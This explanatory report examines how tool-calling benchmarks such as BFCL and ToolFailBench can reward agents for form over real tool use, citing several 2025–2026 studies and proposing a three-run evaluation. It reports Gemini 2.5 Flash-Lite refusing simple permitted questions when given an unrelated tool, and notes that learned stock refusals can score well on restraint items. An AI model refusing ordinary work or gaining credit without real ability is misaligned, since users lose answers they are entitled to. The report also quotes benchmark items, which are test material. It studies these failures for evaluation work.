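Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a simplified copy of an earlier part of the benchmark, includes a question about a loaded die that lands on six 60% of the time. The user asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The only tool computes binomial probabilities from the number of trials n, the number of successes k and the probability of success p. The reference call is:

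`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`

A model can pass by copying three numbers from the question into three labelled slots. The correct answer is about 0.13%, but the test ends with the tool call, so a model that would go on to report 13% gets the same score.

A matching score can also rise while a model gets worse at other things. *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025) reports that a vision-language model for robots became much better at choosing functions and parameters after training on function calling, but lost most of its general abilities. The paper also reports that the model kept its conversational abilities after training on calls set in longer dialogues.

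One BFCL question tests whether a model avoids calling an irrelevant tool. It asks for the perimeter of a rectangle 5 metres long and 4 metres wide, but the only tool available solves quadratic equations. The reference answer is an empty list of calls, so a model passes whether it answers 18 metres or says it cannot help. Qwen3-4B, after learning stock refusals from public data, could therefore do well on questions of this kind while failing most of those that needed a call.

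### What the current version covers

The current version of BFCL is V4, which *Gorilla*, G-REPA's copy of the project's files, dates to July 2025. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) was still using V4 in October 2026. According to Salesforce, a partner in a new audio version, V1 introduced the syntax-tree comparison, V2 added user-contributed tools and requests, and V3 added tasks with several turns and steps. The project's own guide, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists web search, memory, and sensitivity to prompt format as additions in V4. The software can also test LoRA adapters directly.

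EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, gives the formula for the overall score:

0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination.

"Agentic" covers web search and memory. Some multi-turn tasks lack a necessary function or parameter. "Live" and "non-live" questions are both single-turn, but users contributed the live ones, while the non-live ones were written for the benchmark. "Hallucination" measures how well a model refrains from calling a tool when none fits.

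In EvalScope's sample run, the model qwen-plus scored 85% on both single-turn groups and 95% on restraint, but 37.5% on multi-turn tasks and 35.8% on agentic ones. Its overall score was 52.1%. The run used only ten questions per category, so its scores are poor estimates of the model's ability. However, Patil and colleagues also found that leading models did well on single calls and struggled with memory and long tasks.

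V4 is therefore harder to pass on form alone than a test of single calls. But its restraint category counts for only a tenth of the total, so a model that called a tool on every question in that category would lose at most 10 points for it. The meaning of a paper's "BFCL score" for a fine-tuned model depends heavily on which categories it includes. *Notation Matters* (2026), for example, used only the non-live and multi-turn questions.

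### Checking the final answer

A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives credit for any sensible way of reaching it. It also gives full credit when the tool calls were unnecessary. Even without tools, DeepEyesV2 could solve most of the questions it had answered correctly with them.

A high score under normal conditions may also not show how well an agent handles unexpected results. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) altered tool descriptions, user requests, tool outputs and the software environment in 15,456 tests of seven models. The models mostly did well on the unaltered tasks, but changes to tool outputs hurt their performance most.

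A correct answer can even rest on an incomplete argument. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes a problem that asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a Python search, found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

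A short argument would have turned the search into a proof. If the smallest number is n, the two products on one side add up to more than 2n², while the product on the other side is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). From n = 11 onwards, 2n² is larger, so no set can work and searching up to n = 10 is enough. Scoring only the final answer gives the same result whether or not the solution includes this argument.

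Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this failure "tool-induced myopia" in a study that their employer, Megagon Labs, says was accepted to the ACL 2026 conference. The study used 1,000 competition problems for which Python was useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 selected the problems. Two researchers checked 40 problems and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's choices.

They tested seven commercial models with and without a code interpreter. For problems with correct final answers, GPT-5 then compared the two solutions, in random order, for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. The table shows four of the models and the average of all seven:

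| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Judge preferred the solution without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| Average of seven models | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

The paper's summary reports that tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, while models without tools won comparisons of reasoning up to 41.5% more often. These figures come from different models. The 19.3-point gain was for o4-mini, and the judge had almost no preference between its solutions with and without code. The 41.5% figure was for GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions won 58.6% of comparisons without code and 41.4% with it, and which became slightly less accurate with code. Claude Opus 4 had the second-largest gain in accuracy, and the judge preferred its solutions with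 code.

The average preference is therefore small, and the study is weak evidence that models trade good reasoning for accuracy. GPT-5 is the clearest case of accuracy improving while reasoning got worse. The gap in reasoning was generally wider on problems where a model made more tool calls, but those problems may also have been harder.

The researchers also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found the fault in 38 of 70 (54.3%). Because they chose solutions that their other measures had already flagged, this figure is not an estimate of how common the fault is.

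A model's reasoning can change with little effect on its final-answer score. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train GPT-4.1 to treat code as an aid to its reasoning instead of a substitute. Accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 27.6%, but in 58.2% of comparisons the judge preferred the new model's solutions to those of the original model with code.

### Checking that a step is present

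A developer who wants an agent to reason before it acts can measure how often it writes something before a tool call. Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Language to Action in Arabic* with a small text model that turns Arabic requests into calls. They fine-tuned all 270 million of its weights, then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 12,000 examples in which a marked block of reasoning came before the call.

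The LoRA model wrote a reasoning block before the call in all 240 test examples, for a "think-before-call rate" of 1.000. But Nacar and colleagues also enforced the block during testing, so the perfect rate was partly due to the test setup.

The rate measures only whether the block is present. A block that compares two similar tools and rules one out counts the same as one that only repeats the user's request. To test whether the block influences the call, researchers could edit or delete it, much as Somov and colleagues edited models' written findings.

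The LoRA model chose the right function in 99.2% of cases and got the arguments right. However, Nacar and colleagues did not train a matching adapter without the reasoning, and they tested the fully fine-tuned model on a much larger set. Either the reasoning or the extra training may have helped.

Their results for full fine-tuning show more clearly that a model can learn the form of a call before it learns to choose well:

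| Outcome | Before training | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | 80.7% | 0.76% |
| Invented or unwarranted tool call | 0.04% | 24.7% |
| Wrong function | 3.3% | 23.6% |
| Wrong arguments | 5.4% | 20.2% |
| Entirely correct | 0.3% | 20.3% |

Most of the model's earlier outputs were too garbled to contain a recognisable choice, so the rise in wrong functions and arguments does not mean that its judgment got worse. But a score that measured only valid format would be close to 100% for a model that was entirely correct only a fifth of the time.

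The model also scored 100% for making no call when none was needed, and Nacar and colleagues describe training as having preserved this ability. But the original model could barely write a valid call, so its perfect score doesn't show that it could tell when a call was unnecessary.

### Separating skipped, ignored and invented results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) replaces the single score with separate categories of failure. Its 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require a tool, and the other 250 are controls that the model should answer without calling a tool, even though it has the same tools available.

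When a task requires a tool, the tool returns a made-up value that differs from what the model is likely to remember. If a model gives the remembered share price instead of the one the tool returned, for example, it has ignored the result. The model decides whether to call a tool in one step and writes its answer in another, so Soni can tell a skipped call from an ignored result. A third category covers answers that add invented details to the tool's result.

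Soni tested 19 models without further fine-tuning. A set of fixed rules and two language models labelled each attempt by majority vote. These five models show the range:

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented content | Called a tool on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
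| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok-4.3 had the highest score of the 19 models, which averaged 75.0%. Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which more often called the tool and ignored its output.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B differ by less than three points in correct tool use, but Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on more than three-quarters of the controls, while Qwen2.5-7B never did. Size does not explain this difference, because Qwen2.5-72B also made no calls on the controls.

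Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on about 79% of the tasks that required one and on 98% of those that did not. Soni calls this pattern "Always-Call", although the recorded rate was lower on the tasks that required a tool. Some of the calls that appear skipped may have been failed attempts, since Soni counts only calls that ran. Even so, the model's calls did not indicate that it had recognised a need for a tool.

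The model glm-4-9b, which wasn't in the main comparison, made no valid tool calls on the tasks that required one. It still wrote some answers as if it had, with "Per", a tool's name and plausible values. Searching the answers for mentions of a tool would have counted these as tool use.

A superficial agent could still do well on much of ToolFailBench. In the tasks that require a tool, the right answer is always the value the tool returned, so an agent that copies every result gets full marks on them. An agent that doubts a surprising share price may fail. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents use results, but not whether they can recognise bad ones. Yang and colleagues found that many models fail to recognise bad results.

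The labels are also imperfect. The three raters had an agreement score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By the fixed rules alone, Grok-4.3 used the tool correctly in 80.7% of tasks instead of 86.3%. Both methods still rank it first or tied for first.

### Unused tools that change the answer

Low call counts can be as misleading as high ones. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, on ten subjects. They put each question to six models, once with no tools and once with a tool on the same subject that could not answer it. For the planet question, the tool looked up current astronomical data.

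| Model | Correct with no tool | Correct with an unnecessary tool | Questions with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| All six | 98.2% | 63.5% | 24.6% |

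Needless calls may explain much of Llama's loss, but not Flash-Lite's. Without tools, Flash-Lite correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather lookup tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer.

A test that measured only how often a model avoided calling the tool would rank Flash-Lite (92.2%) above Grok (84.0%), although Grok answered every question correctly and Flash-Lite fewer than a quarter. Paturi and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks, including BFCL, do not check whether the model could have answered without the tool.

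They then added an instruction that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer. Average accuracy with the unnecessary tool rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, which fits their explanation. But the instruction also reduced GPT-OSS 20B's tool use on questions that needed the tool, from 94.4% to 72.4%.

Each model answered each question only once per condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, including its own. Neither limitation could plausibly explain a 76-point drop. But the size of the effect varies so much between models that the average is a poor predictor of the effect on any other model, including one tuned with LoRA.

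### The fewest measurements that would help

Running each question three times would be enough to distinguish frequent tool calling from useful tool calling. The agent has no tools in the first run and working tools in the second. In the third, it makes the same calls but receives altered results.

Comparing accuracy in the first two runs would catch failures like Flash-Lite's, which a call count would miss. The tool-free run also shows which questions the agent needs help with, so a developer can calculate the call rate separately for those it fails without tools and those it can already answer. One overall rate is not enough because an agent may call tools at least as readily when it does not need them as when it does, as Llama-3.1-8B did on ToolFailBench.

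The third run alters the tool results to test whether the agent used them. ToolFailBench does this by returning values that contradict the model's memory. The altered results should include irrelevant content and plausible errors. A measure of confidence, such as Visual Evidence Gain, would also detect results that only confirmed the agent's answer.

Suppose an agent calls a tool once on 900 of 1,000 questions. It can answer 600 of the 1,000 without tools, and 520 of its calls are on those questions. For 95 of the other 380 calls, altering the tool's result changes the agent's answer or its confidence. The call rate is 90%, but only 95 of the 900 calls, or about 11%, were both needed and used. Running each question several times would make this estimate more reliable.

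These runs do not show how well the agent reasons about the results it uses. A developer would need a fourth measurement for that, comparing the reasoning in correct solutions with and without tools, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did. The Arabic model's perfect think-before-call rate could not replace this comparison, because the rate would be the same even if no block contained useful reasoning.
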